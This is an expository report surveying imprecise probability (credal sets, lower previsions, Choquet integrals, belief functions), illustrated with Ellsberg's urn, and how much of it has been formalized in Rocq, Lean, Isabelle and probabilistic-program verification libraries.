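# The absence of imprecise probability and credal sets from formal proof libraries

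## What are credal sets, lower previsions and proof libraries?

Imprecise probability is a branch of mathematics for situations in which the evidence does not single out one probability distribution. It represents uncertainty by a set of distributions, or by a function that assigns numbers to events but, unlike a probability, need not be additive. Statisticians, economists, engineers and philosophers use it. A proof library is a maintained collection of definitions and theorems whose proofs a computer has checked step by step. The large libraries contain much of ordinary probability theory but hardly any imprecise probability.

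### The urn and its credal set

Daniel Ellsberg published the standard example in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random.

The probability of red is 1/3. The probability of black is some number b between 0 and 2/3, and yellow gets the rest, 2/3 − b. A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions that together represent one state of uncertainty. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of any two of its members, and "closed" means that it contains its limit points. For the urn, the credal set is the line segment of all distributions (1/3, b, 2/3 − b). Strictly speaking the urn has only 61 possible compositions, so the segment fills in gaps between them, but this does no harm: an expected value changes linearly with b, so its smallest and largest values sit at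 the two ends of the segment either way. (To learn from evidence, one conditions each distribution in the set separately.)

In this report, a credal set is always closed and convex, though usage varies a little elsewhere. In the summer-school slides *Imprecise probability foundations*, Quaeghebeur (2026) calls any non-empty set of distributions credal, and warns that using sets that are not closed and convex can make a difference to decision rules.

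The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the credal set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest.

| Event | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | 0 | 2/3 |
| yellow | 0 | 2/3 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| red or black | 1/3 | 1 |
| red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |

Black and yellow each have lower probability 0, but "black or yellow" has lower probability 2/3. This is consistent because one distribution in the set gives black probability 0 and a different one gives yellow probability 0, while every distribution gives "black or yellow" probability 2/3.

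The lower-probability column is an example of a capacity, a set function that assigns 0 to the empty set and 1 to the whole space, and never assigns a larger event a smaller value. A capacity need not be additive. (A "Choquet capacity" in measure theory is a different object with extra continuity conditions.) A capacity v is 2-monotone if v(A or B) + v(A and B) is at least v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B. The urn's capacity is 2-monotone. For example, with A = "red or black" and B = "red or yellow", the left side is 1 + 1/3 and the right side is 1/3 + 1/3.

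The core of a capacity is the set of all probability distributions that give every event at least the value the capacity gives it. For the urn, red must get at least 1/3 and "black or yellow" at least 2/3, so red gets exactly 1/3 and b remains free. The core is therefore the credal set we started from.

### Gambles and prices

A gamble is a bounded function that assigns a payoff to each possible outcome. For example, one gamble pays 2 on red, 1 on black and 0 on yellow, in units that the holder values equally. Its expected value is 2 × 1/3 + b = 2/3 + b. Over the credal set, this ranges from a minimum of 2/3 (no black balls) to a maximum of 4/3 (no yellow balls).

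That number can be read as a price. A lower prevision is a function that gives each gamble its highest acceptable buying price, or more exactly the supremum of the acceptable buying prices (Miranda, *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*). Somebody whose uncertainty is the urn's credal set will buy the gamble for anything below 2/3 and sell it for anything above 4/3, but will do neither in between. The theory grew out of Bruno de Finetti's betting argument for ordinary probability, though de Finetti himself ruled out such a gap. He held that anyone unwilling to buy at a given price must be happy to sell at it. If the buying and selling prices agree for every gamble, they are expected values under a single distribution.

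Not every list of buying prices makes sense. Suppose you offer 1/4 for a bet that pays 1 on black and 1/4 for a bet that pays 1 on yellow, but only 1/3 for a bet that pays 1 on either. Holding the first two bets is the same as holding the third, and you have already agreed to pay 1/2 for them. Walley's theory calls a lower prevision coherent when it has no inconsistencies of this kind. If the prices cover all gambles, coherence comes down to these conditions:

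- the price of a gamble is at least its worst payoff;
- multiplying a gamble by a positive number multiplies its price by that number;
- the price of a sum of two gambles is at least the sum of their prices.

Replacing "at least" with "equal to" in the last condition would give ordinary expectation. The envelope theorem, which Seamus Bradley states in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* on the subject, is that a lower prevision is coherent if and only if it equals the least expected value over some set of distributions. Different sets can produce the same lower prevision, but only one of them is closed and convex. Coherent lower previsions and credal sets are therefore two descriptions of the same thing. A coherent lower prevision is also called a lower expectation.

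The Choquet integral reaches the same kind of number from the capacity alone, without mentioning any distribution. The idea is to slice the gamble into horizontal layers. Ours pays at least 1 on "red or black", an event of capacity 1/3, and it pays at least 2 on "red", also of capacity 1/3. Each layer is 1 unit thick, so the integral is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. In general, for a gamble whose positive payoffs are a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ and which otherwise pays 0, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Choquet integral* gives the formula

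(a₁ − 0) · v(payoff at least a₁) + (a₂ − a₁) · v(payoff at least a₂) + … + (aₙ − aₙ₋₁) · v(payoff at least aₙ).

If v happens to be an ordinary measure, this is the ordinary Lebesgue integral.

The Choquet integral is additive only for gambles that never move in opposite directions from one outcome to another. Our gamble is the sum of a bet on red and a bet on red or black, which meet this condition, so its integral is the sum of theirs, 1/3 + 1/3. A bet on black and a bet on yellow do move in opposite directions, and additivity fails because each has integral 0 but their sum has integral 2/3.

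The least expected value and the Choquet integral both came to 2/3 because of a property of the capacity. Schmeidler showed in 1986 that the Choquet integral equals the least expected value over the core for every gamble exactly when the capacity is 2-monotone. Gilboa and Schmeidler recount this result in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, where they call such capacities "convex".

### From sets to choices

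A credal set alone does not determine which act to choose. Maxmin expected utility ranks acts by their least expected utility over the credal set, and it accounts for the choices Ellsberg noticed people making about his urn. Offered a prize for red or the same prize for black, many people take red. Offered the prize for "black or yellow" or for "red or yellow", many of the same people take "black or yellow". No single distribution supports both choices by expected utility, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires black to be more probable than red. The maxmin rule supports both, since the lower probabilities are 1/3 for red against 0 for black, and 2/3 for "black or yellow" against 1/3 for "red or yellow".

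Gilboa and Schmeidler characterized the people who choose this way. Besides routine requirements (the person can rank any two acts, consistently and without jumps, and prefers better outcomes), they assume two things about mixtures. Mixing two acts in the same proportion with the same constant payoff must not reverse their ranking. And if a person is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of the two must be at least as good as either. The urn shows why the second assumption is plausible: a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0 by the maxmin rule, but half of one plus half of the other pays 1/2 whenever the ball is not red, which is worth 1/3. Their theorem is that a ranking meets these requirements if and only if some utility function and some closed convex set of distributions reproduce it by the maxmin rule. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent between everything.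 (The distributions here are finitely additive: they need only add up over finitely many disjoint events. For an urn with three outcomes that is no restriction at all.)

### Where the ideas come from

These concepts come from different fields. Gustave Choquet developed capacities and their integral in the 1950s, in pure analysis. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer built a theory of evidence on belief functions, a special class of capacities that come from non-negative masses on sets of outcomes. For the urn, we can put mass 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}, without saying how the second mass splits. The value of an event is then the total mass of the sets contained in it, which reproduces the lower-probability column above. The price-based approach began in 1961, when C.A.B. Smith questioned de Finetti's rule about buying and selling. Peter Williams took it further in 1975, and Peter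 Walley's 1991 book, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, developed it into a full theory of statistical inference. Miranda notes that Walley's theory contains most of the other models as special cases, including belief functions and 2-monotone capacities.

One of the main reasons Bradley gives in *Imprecise Probabilities* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) for preferring a set of distributions to a single one is that a set can reflect how much evidence supports a belief. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses and someone who knows nothing about the coin may both give heads a probability of one half. A credal set can distinguish them by assigning the single value 1/2 to the first person and the whole interval from 0 to 1 to the second. A Bayesian can answer that one distribution already captures the difference, because another toss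 barely changes the first person's belief but changes the second's a lot. A Bayesian can also answer that Ellsberg's subjects may suspect that whoever offers the bet has an edge. Bradley grants the point about further tosses but thinks it cannot justify preferring to bet on the well-tested coin.

AI alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. They took up this mathematics because an agent in the real world cannot expect its hypotheses to include the true environment. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues that the world is too complex for any agent to model exactly, especially an agent that is part of it. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* credits to Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, therefore lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions and has the agent maximize its worst-case expected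 payoff over that set.

### Proof assistants and their libraries

A proof assistant is software in which a person writes definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. The best-known are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq). Each has a kernel, a small piece of code that checks every step of a proof against the rules of a fixed logic. The rest of the software can search for steps and fill in tedious detail, but the kernel must still check the result, so an error in the search code cannot by itself get a false theorem accepted.

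The kernel does not check that a definition means what its author intended. Suppose someone defines the least expected value in Lean with the usual notation for "the infimum over all p in C". Lean unfolds this into an infimum over all p of a second infimum, taken over proofs that p belongs to C. For a p outside C there are no such proofs, and Mathlib, Lean's main library, sets the infimum of an empty set of real numbers to 0. Every distribution outside the credal set therefore contributes a 0, and the least expected value of our gamble comes out as 0 instead of 2/3. The kernel still accepts the definition. A reader who trusts the kernel can therefore skip the proofs but still has to read a theorem's statement and every definition it depends on. For this reason, Dvořák (2026) identifies this trusted part of each project in the doctoral thesis *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4*, and prefers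 definitions that readers can recognize to ones that make the proofs easier.

Proof libraries exist so that people don't have to define the real numbers again for each new theorem. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mathlib dates from 2017 and had reached 1.9 million lines of code. Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs was larger, at 4.8 million lines, though about half of its articles dealt with particular algorithms.

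A library can lack a theorem or a definition, and a missing definition is the greater obstacle. If only the theorem is missing, anyone can state it, mark the proof as still to come, and build on it. If one of its terms is undefined, the theorem cannot be stated. For example, stating Schmeidler's result about the Choquet integral in a proof assistant requires definitions of capacity, 2-monotone, core and Choquet integral. These definitions involve choices, such as whether the set of outcomes is finite, whether probabilities are finitely or countably additive, and which topology is used to define closed sets of distributions. Everything proved afterwards depends on these choices. Dvořák recommends fixing all definitions and main statements before starting any proof, so that the content does not drift towards whatever is easiest to prove. He also admits that his own projects did not always manage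 this. Some first attempts at formal definitions or statements made the intended results impossible to prove, and he and his collaborators had to change them.

Mathlib is a central library with one connected body of definitions and mandatory review of every contribution. Many large formalizations are separate projects, kept in their own repositories, that import Mathlib and add to it. Dvořák's thesis presents four of these, on linear optimization, constraint satisfaction, matroids and formal grammars, all tied to the version of Mathlib from 1 April 2025. People working on a separate project can choose their own definitions without persuading Mathlib's reviewers, but Mathlib keeps changing, and code written for one version may not compile with the next. Baanen and colleagues warn that if keeping up becomes too onerous, it may become impossible to contribute the results back. A theory can therefore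 be absent from Mathlib while a separate repository contains a good part of it, so a search for imprecise probability has to cover both.

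## How much of the theory has been formalized under its own name?

Judging from a few searches, only a small part of the theory has been formalized under its own name. The main piece is Bel-Games, a Rocq project that contains belief functions on finite sets and, in a later version, capacities. Lean has two definitions of a Choquet capacity, but both are used to prove theorems about ordinary measures, and neither definition's documentation lists a Choquet integral.

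The searches were run on the web in late 2026. Two were for a Choquet integral and for Choquet capacities in Lean and Mathlib, and another was for papers about belief functions in proof assistants. No search covered Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs, Lean's package index or Mizar (an older proof assistant with its own large library), and none used the terms "lower prevision" or "credal set". Formalizations may therefore exist in those places or under those terms, and the evidence for a gap is much weaker for Isabelle and Mizar than for Lean.

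Even where somebody did search, finding nothing is weak evidence of absence. The search engine may not have indexed the file, or the file may use a different name for the concept. For example, people who verify randomized programs work with lower expectations but usually call them something else. One of the Lean files below contains a construction that yields the upper probabilities of Ellsberg's urn, which a search for "upper probability" would miss.

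### Bel-Games

*Bel-Games* (Pomeret-Coquot, Fargier and Martin-Dorel, 2023) uses Coq, since renamed Rocq, to re-prove the results of *Games of Incomplete Information* (2022). In a game of incomplete information, each player has private information, called the player's type, and must act without knowing the other players' types. The usual model is a Bayesian game, which has a probability distribution over the combinations of types. The 2022 paper replaces this distribution with a belief function and shows that every game of this kind has an equivalent without any uncertainty.

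The urn shows how the uncertainty disappears. Suppose Bob has drawn a ball and looked at it, and Ann has not seen it. Each of them picks an action, and the payoffs depend on both actions and on the colour. Ann's uncertainty about Bob's type is the belief function with mass 1/3 on {red} and mass 2/3 on {black, yellow}. Now pretend that Bob is three people, Red Bob, Black Bob and Yellow Bob, and that each of them picks an action. If Ann assumes the worst within each set that carries mass, her payoff is

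1/3 × (payoff against Red Bob) + 2/3 × (the smaller of the payoffs against Black Bob and Yellow Bob).

Once all four have acted, this is just a number. The rules no longer involve a hidden colour, so we have an ordinary four-player game. Ann's payoff is also the sum of her payoffs in two smaller games, one with Red Bob and one with Black Bob and Yellow Bob together. Game theorists call a game that splits up like this hypergraphical.

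Howson and Rosenthal had proved a theorem of this kind for ordinary probabilities, where each portion of mass is assigned to a single colour, so Ann would play each of her small games with only one Bob. *Games of Incomplete Information* extends the theorem to belief functions and to any number of players. It also shows that the complexity of the conversion is polynomial in the degree of k-additivity, which is the size of the largest set that has mass (1 for an ordinary probability, 2 for the urn). The conversion allows existing algorithms for ordinary games to be used on the new ones.

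Pomeret-Coquot and colleagues gave three different proofs of the extended theorem. They first had to build a general theory of belief functions with finite support and define games and their solution concepts. This groundwork is more interesting for a library than the proofs, since people who don't work on games could still use the belief functions.

"Finite support" makes the work much easier, because a belief function is then a finite list of sets with their masses, and computing with it means adding finitely many terms. For example, the Choquet integral of the gamble that pays 2 on red, 1 on black and 0 on yellow is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0 = 2/3, because the worst payoff in {black, yellow} is 0. We got the same value from horizontal layers. The calculation needs no topology or measure theory, and it is the same whether probabilities are finitely or countably additive.

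A finite theory can't handle many ordinary problems. A length that could be anywhere between 1 and 2 metres has infinitely many possible values. An endless sequence of coin tosses also has infinitely many possible outcomes, and we need such sequences to state what somebody would learn in the long run. A finite theory can treat the first million tosses, but it can't express a limit theorem about a single infinite sequence.

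Belief functions also cannot represent some credal sets, even over finitely many outcomes. Suppose three horses run and you know only that none of them has a better than even chance of winning. Each horse then has lower probability 0, and each pair has lower probability 1/2, since the third horse's probability is at most 1/2. To reproduce these values with masses, each pair would need a mass of 1/2, for a total of 3/2. Masses must sum to 1, so the set of all three horses would need a mass of −1/2, but a belief function allows no negative masses. The lower probability in this example is still a 2-monotone capacity.

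### The later version

The later version of Bel-Games is general enough to include such cases. In Rocq's *package coq-belgames* (2023), the description of version 1.1.1, from February 2023, covers only belief functions. The description of version 2.0.0, from November 2023, lists several theories of uncertainty, including imprecise probabilities, and its keywords include "imprecise probability theory". In the project's README, Pomeret-Coquot, Martin-Dorel and Fargier describe structures for mass functions and for capacities, and note that the extended code matches Pomeret-Coquot's PhD thesis. They have moved the code for the 2023 paper to a separate branch.

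The full title of version 2.0.0 refers to "Non-Monotonic Capacities", which looks like a contradiction because capacities are monotone by the usual definition. Presumably the word covers a wider class of set functions here. Anyone building on the code would need to check the definition, since a theorem about 2-monotone capacities could differ if "capacity" does not already imply monotonicity.

I would not expect the extended version to go beyond finite sets.

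It depends only on Rocq itself and the algebra part of MathComp, one of the main Rocq libraries, and neither supplies measure theory.

Version 2.0.0 of the package works only with Coq 8.16 to 8.18, which excludes every release since Coq was renamed Rocq. No other package in the index depends on it. Some of the work did reach a central library. Pomeret-Coquot lists lemmas from the project that MathComp's maintainers accepted into their algebra library in 2022. These lemmas are presumably general-purpose, so the belief functions themselves were probably not included.

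### Choquet capacities in Lean

Capacities entered Lean because of a problem in ordinary probability. The projection of a measurable set of pairs (x, t), where t is a real number, is the set of every x that occurs in at least one pair. This projection need not be measurable, so it might not have a probability. Such projections are hard to avoid with random paths. For example, the event that a path ever enters some region is the projection of the set of pairs (path, time) for which the path is in the region at that time.

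Almost Sure's *Choquet's Capacitability Theorem and Measurable Projection* (2019) explains how capacities help prove the measurable projection theorem. Every set A has an outer probability, the infimum of the probabilities of measurable sets containing A, and an inner probability, the supremum over measurable sets inside A. If the two agree, A differs from a measurable set only by something of probability zero, and we can give A that common value. It is therefore enough to find a measurable set inside the projection with the same outer probability. The argument uses only a few properties of outer probability, and Choquet's capacitability theorem holds for any set function that has them.

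A Lean project on Brownian motion contains one version of these properties. In *BrownianMotion.Choquet.Capacity*, a capacity is relative to a chosen collection p of sets. It assigns every set a value from 0 to infinity, subject to three conditions:

- a larger set never gets a smaller value;
- the value of the union of an increasing sequence of sets is the supremum of their values;
- the value of the intersection of a decreasing sequence of sets from p is the infimum of their values.

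The other version, *FLT_Proofs.PureMath.ChoquetCapacity*, comes from a learning theory project. It has the same conditions, except that the one on decreasing sequences applies to a fixed collection, the closed sets of a topological space. The same definition appears under the same Lean name in zetesis-puremath's *Choquet capacity*, part of a blueprint (a readable outline of a formalization that links each statement to its Lean code). The learning-theory file describes itself as a candidate for Mathlib.

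If we take p to be the closed sets, the two definitions impose the same conditions, but someone still has to write a conversion between them, which should be easy. The Brownian motion project packages the function and the proofs of its properties into one object, while the other definition is a property of a given function.

The main theorems also differ a little. Both concern analytic sets, a class that includes the projections of measurable sets in the usual spaces. In the Brownian motion project, an analytic set has subsets that are countable intersections of sets from p and whose capacities are arbitrarily close to its own, provided p contains the empty set and is closed under finite unions and intersections. In the other version, the space is Polish, as the real line is, and the capacity of an analytic set equals the supremum of the capacities of its compact subsets.

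Both projects then apply the theorem to ordinary finite measures. The Brownian motion file ends with a proof of the measurable projection theorem, that for any finite measure, the projection of a measurable set is measurable up to a set of measure zero. The learning-theory file shows that the measure of an analytic set is the supremum of the measures of its compact subsets.

The urn's lower probability is a capacity under both Lean definitions. With three outcomes, a sequence of sets cannot keep growing or shrinking forever, so the conditions on sequences hold trivially. With infinitely many outcomes, they can fail. Suppose you know nothing about some natural number. The lower probability that it is at most n is 0 for every n, because the number could always be larger. But the events "at most 1", "at most 2" and so on increase to the whole space, which has lower probability 1. The supremum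 of the values is 0 and the value of the union is 1, so this lower probability is not a capacity under either definition, even though it is one of the simplest belief functions, with mass 1 on the set of all natural numbers.

Both definitions are also too broad, because neither requires the empty set to have value 0 or the whole space to have value 1. The function that gives every set the value 5 therefore counts as a capacity under both.

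The Brownian motion project comes closest to imprecise probability in an intermediate step called `comp_fst`, which takes a capacity on one space and defines a capacity on pairs. The new capacity of a set of pairs is the old capacity of its projection onto the first coordinate. This construction gives exactly the urn's upper probabilities if we describe each draw as a pair. The first coordinate records whether the ball is red (probability 1/3) or not (2/3), and the second is black or yellow, which matters only if the ball is not red. The events "black", "yellow" and "black or yellow" all project onto "not red", so each gets 2/3.

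Neither file's documentation lists a Choquet integral, and theorems about which sets are measurable do not require one. The integral would not be hard to define, but the theorems that make it useful, such as Schmeidler's result about the core, would have to be formalized separately.

### Two near misses in Mathlib

Two things in Mathlib superficially resemble imprecise probability. One is the outer measure, which gives a value to every set and need not be additive. It must be subadditive, meaning that the value of a union is at most the sum of the values, whereas capacities have no such condition, as PlanetMath's *Choquet capacity* notes. The urn's lower probability is not subadditive, because black and yellow have 0 each and 2/3 together.

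The urn's upper probability does obey it and is an outer measure. But the standard construction, due to Carathéodory, keeps only the events that split every other event additively. Black fails this condition because it splits "black or yellow" into two parts whose upper probabilities add up to 4/3, while the upper probability of the whole is 2/3. Apart from the empty event and the certain one, only "red" and "not red" meet the condition. The construction therefore keeps only the events whose probabilities were already known exactly and discards the imprecise ones.

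The other near miss is Mathlib's "lower Lebesgue integral". For a non-negative function f, Mathlib defines it as the supremum of the integrals of simple functions (measurable functions that take finitely many values) that lie below f. "Lower" means that we approach f from below, with a single measure throughout, whereas a lower expectation is a minimum over many measures. The same file has theorems about infima and integrals, but there the infimum runs over functions and the measure stays fixed.

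For measurable functions, the lower integral is the ordinary integral and is therefore additive. According to mathlib's *`lintegral_add` holds if 1 function is measurable*, additivity holds as long as one of the two functions is measurable. For arbitrary functions, the integral of the sum is only guaranteed to be at least the sum of the integrals. Coherent lower previsions satisfy the same condition on sums, so the lower integral does resemble them when the functions are non-measurable.

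We can compute the urn's prices this way. We declare only "red", "not red" and the two trivial events measurable, and give "red" probability 1/3 and "not red" probability 2/3. The gamble that pays 2, 1 and 0 is then not measurable, because it distinguishes black from yellow. The largest measurable function below it pays 2 on red and 0 otherwise. Its integral is 2/3, which is the gamble's lower prevision. The bets on black and on yellow each get 0, and their sum gets 2/3, as they should.

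This method works for the urn because we know the exact probability of each block of a partition and nothing about how that probability is divided within a block. If we learn that at least 10 of the balls are black, the lower probability of black rises to 1/9 and its upper probability stays at 2/3. No choice of measurable events on the three colours can reproduce these values. If "black" is measurable, it has a single probability, and if it is not, the bet on black has lower integral 0. Mathlib's lower integral therefore gives some lower previsions but cannot serve as their general definition.

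### Ordinary decision theory

More of the corresponding part of ordinary decision theory has been formalized. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the classic justification of expected utility, has machine-checked proofs in both Isabelle and Lean. It concerns a person who ranks lotteries with known probabilities. There is a utility function whose expected value reproduces the ranking if and only if the ranking is complete, consistent and free of jumps, and mixing two lotteries in the same proportion with any third lottery never reverses their order.

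Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem about the maxmin rule has the same overall form as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but it assumes less about mixtures, and its proof has to produce a credal set as well as a utility function. The existing proofs do not cover a bet on black from Ellsberg's urn, because nobody knows the probability of winning and so the bet is not a lottery in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

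| Concept | System | Scope | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief functions | Rocq (Bel-Games) | Finite support; games and the extended Howson–Rosenthal theorem | Separate package; code for the 2023 paper on its own branch |
| Capacities, as general set functions | Rocq (Bel-Games 2.0.0) | Probably finite sets only | Separate package for Coq 8.16 to 8.18; no package depends on it |
| Choquet capacity relative to a collection of sets | Lean (Brownian motion project) | Capacitability and measurable projection | Separate project |
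| Choquet capacity with closed sets | Lean (learning-theory project, zetesis-puremath) | Capacitability on Polish spaces | Separate projects; candidate for Mathlib |
| Choquet integral | Lean | None known | Web search found none |
| Lower Lebesgue integral | Lean (Mathlib) | Non-negative functions, one measure | In Mathlib; not a general lower prevision |
| Lower previsions and credal sets | All systems | Unknown | Not searched by name |
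| Any of the imprecise concepts above | Archive of Formal Proofs, Mizar, Lean's package index | Unknown | Not searched |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Isabelle and Lean | Lotteries with known probabilities | Proved in both |

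## Which formalized results about programs already contain lower expectations?

Researchers who verify randomized programs have formalized lower expectations, which they call weakest preexpectations, in at least three proof assistants: Isabelle, Lean and the older system HOL. The programs flip coins and also leave some choices open. A weakest preexpectation is the expected payoff that a program guarantees when an adversary makes the open choices, which is the lowest expected payoff over a set of distributions. However, the sets all come from programs, and none of these formalizations appears to prove that every coherent lower prevision comes from a credal set.

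### Two coins and an adversary

Suppose a program lets an adversary pick one of two coins and then flips it. The first coin lands heads with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 1/2. A bet that pays 1 on heads has a guaranteed expected value of 1/3, because the adversary can pick the first coin. For a bet that pays 1 on tails, the guaranteed value is 1/2, because the adversary can pick the second. Together the two bets always pay 1, which is more than 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6, the sum of their separate guarantees. The sum is lower because it assumes the worst coin for each bet, while the adversary can pick only one coin. The guaranteed value is therefore superadditive (a sum is worth at least as much as its parts) but not additive.

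The program has two possible output distributions. Credal sets are convex, so the credal set here is the segment between them, which contains every probability of heads from 1/3 to 1/2. The adversary can produce any distribution in this segment by randomizing its choice of coin. As with the urn, including the distributions between the two endpoints does not change any guaranteed value.

Such programs are usually written in pGCL, the probabilistic guarded command language, which adds coin flips to Edsger Dijkstra's guarded command language from the 1970s. *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (2017) describes a pGCL program as a function from starting states to sets of discrete distributions, where a set with more than one member represents an adversary's choice. This choice is called demonic, and *An expectation transformer approach to predicate abstraction and data independence*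 (2010) pictures a "minimal-seeking demon" making it. In "angelic" choice, a helper maximizes the payoff instead.

The weakest preexpectation is computed backwards from a gamble X on the final states:

- for an assignment, take the value of X after the assignment;
- for a coin flip that runs program C with probability p and program D otherwise, take p times the value of C plus 1 − p times the value of D;
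- for a demonic choice between C and D, take the smaller of their values;
- for C followed by D, compute the value of D in each state where C could stop, and use these values as the gamble for C.

A loop needs a fixed point, which I'll come to below. For the two coins, the rules give

min(1/3 × X(heads) + 2/3 × X(tails), 1/2 × X(heads) + 1/2 × X(tails)).

This is a coherent lower prevision, but a program that can run forever may not produce one, because the gamble pays nothing if the program never stops. If a program runs forever with probability 1/4, a gamble that pays 1 in every final state has a lower expectation of only 3/4, which is below its worst payoff and so violates coherence. We can restore coherence by adding an outcome, "never stops", on which the gamble pays 0. In the "liberal" weakest preexpectation, which is for payoffs between 0 and 1, the gamble pays 1 on that outcome instead.

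| Program verification | Imprecise probability |
|---|---|
| Postexpectation | Gamble, but never negative and possibly unbounded |
| Scheduler (a rule for making the open choices) | Selects one distribution from the set |
| Demonic weakest preexpectation | Lower expectation |
| Angelic weakest preexpectation | Upper expectation |

### Formalizing the rules alone

*Probabilistic guarded commands mechanized in HOL* (Hurd, McIver and Morgan, 2005) formalizes the calculus and uses conditions that come close to coherence. In his slides *Mechanizing the Probabilistic Guarded Command Language*, Hurd calls a function from gambles to guaranteed values "healthy" if it is feasible, sublinear and continuous. A function is feasible if the guaranteed value never exceeds the gamble's best payoff. Sublinearity has three parts, which concern multiplying a gamble by a constant, adding two gambles and subtracting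 a constant.

The name "sublinear" is confusing because in most of mathematics a sublinear function gives a sum at most the sum of the values, while the two-coin program gives a sum of payoffs more than the sum of their values. The condition for demonic programs has to allow this, so its part about sums is the superadditivity of lower previsions. The part about subtraction is also an inequality. Subtracting c from every payoff lowers the guaranteed value by at most c, and may lower it by less because a run that never stops has no payoff to subtract c from.

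David Cock's *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) takes a similar route. His development is in the Archive of Formal Proofs, so the Archive does contain lower expectations, whether or not they go by that name there. Cock builds his rules on a weaker notion of health than the standard one. *Theory Transformers* (Cock, 2014) explains that the standard condition is sublinearity for demonic programs and superlinearity for angelic ones, and it extracts a core of monotonicity, feasibility and scaling that suits both. The development treats sublinearity separately.

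Cock defines a program directly as a function from gambles to gambles (one guaranteed value for each starting state), rather than defining a syntax and then assigning a meaning to each piece. This may be the most useful feature of his work for a library of imprecise probability, because someone could state a theorem about all functions that meet the health conditions, including functions that no pGCL program computes.

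*pGCL for Isabelle* (Cock, 2025) includes the Monty Hall problem as an example. A host hides a prize behind one of three doors, the player picks a door, and the host opens another door without the prize. If the player picks at random and then switches, she wins whenever her first pick was wrong. This has probability 2/3 whatever choices an adversary makes for the host, so 2/3 is the guaranteed value even without a specified distribution for where the host hides the prize.

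Cock does not prove that his rules agree with what happens when a program runs. The rule for demonic choice takes a minimum at each open choice, and a proof is needed to show that these separate minima together give the minimum over the adversary's whole strategies.

### Markov decision processes

Bøving and Matheja (2026), in *Securing the Foundations of an Intermediate Language for Probabilistic Program Verification*, give such a proof in Lean, built on Mathlib. They start from Markov decision processes (MDPs), a standard model of systems in which some steps are random and others are choices. Each state of an MDP has one or more actions, and each action has a probability distribution over the next state. A scheduler picks an action based on the states visited so far. Fixing a scheduler leaves only the randomness, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain.

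The formalization first uses the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem to construct a probability distribution over infinite paths for each scheduler. Together, the schedulers give a set of such distributions. This already goes beyond Bel-Games, whose belief functions have finite support.

Bøving and Matheja then attach a non-negative cost to each state. This cost can be any payoff; for a program, it is the value of the gamble in the state where the program stops. The expected cost under a scheduler is the supremum, over all n, of the expected total cost along paths of n steps. The demonic value is the infimum of these expected costs over all schedulers.

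There is a second way to compute the value. Start with any guess v(s) for the value of each state s, and replace it by

cost(s) + the minimum over actions a of the sum over next states t of P(t | s, a) × v(t).

This replacement is called the Bellman operator. Its least fixed point is the smallest v it leaves unchanged. In the two-coin program with a bet on heads, the start has cost 0 and two actions, so its value is min(1/3, 1/2) = 1/3.

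Bøving and Matheja prove that the least fixed point equals the optimal expected cost over schedulers, for both angelic and demonic nondeterminism. The angelic proof only swaps two suprema. The demonic proof swaps an infimum over schedulers with a supremum over the number of steps, which can change the result. For example, suppose the adversary can choose any natural number k, and the program then waits k steps and incurs a cost of 1. Every scheduler eventually gives a cost of 1. But for any fixed n, the adversary can choose a wait longer than n, so the least cost within n steps is 0, and the supremum over n is also 0. The same problem with limits arose for the lower probability of an unknown natural number.

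They avoid the problem by assuming that each state has only finitely many actions and successors. In every state, some action then attains the minimum when the Bellman operator is applied to its least fixed point. Choosing one such action for each state gives a scheduler that doesn't depend on the history and whose expected cost is exactly the least fixed point. The adversary can therefore lower the expected cost to the least fixed point but no further, because an infimum of suprema is never less than the corresponding supremum of infima.

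In the Lean formalization, each pGCL program becomes an MDP whose states record the variables' values and the part of the program left to run. A demonic choice becomes a state with a left and a right action. The main soundness theorem is that the weakest preexpectation equals the optimal expected cost of this MDP. The theorem is named `pGCL.op_eq_wp` in the Lean documentation, *probabilistic Guarded Command Language (pGCL)*.

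Superadditivity follows quickly for programs without running costs. Under any scheduler, the expected value of X + Y is the expected value of X plus that of Y, and each of these is at least its infimum over all schedulers. The infimum for X + Y is therefore at least the sum of the two infima.

Bøving and Matheja also prove a version of a basic identity of imprecise probability, that the lower expectation of Y equals 1 minus the upper expectation of 1 − Y. For the two coins, the lower probability of heads is 1/3, which is 1 minus the upper probability of tails, 2/3. Their theorem covers liberal preexpectations of payoffs between 0 and 1. Taking the complement swaps demon and angel, and also swaps the payoffs of 0 and 1 for runs that never stop. They had to define a new calculus to keep track of this.

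Much of this already existed in Isabelle. According to Bøving and Matheja, Johannes Hölzl formalized MDPs there and proved that the weakest preexpectation calculus and a calculus for expected running times are sound for them. Maximilian Schäffeler and Mohammad Abdulaziz later built on his work to formalize similar fixed-point results. The Lean version adds a liberal calculus and conditioning, both with soundness proofs.

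### Convex sets as results of programs

All of these formalizations produce a number, the guaranteed value. Reynald Affeldt and colleagues instead used Coq to formalize a monad that combines probability with nondeterminism, in which the result of a program is itself a convex set of distributions. A monad is a construction that specifies how to run one program on the results of another.

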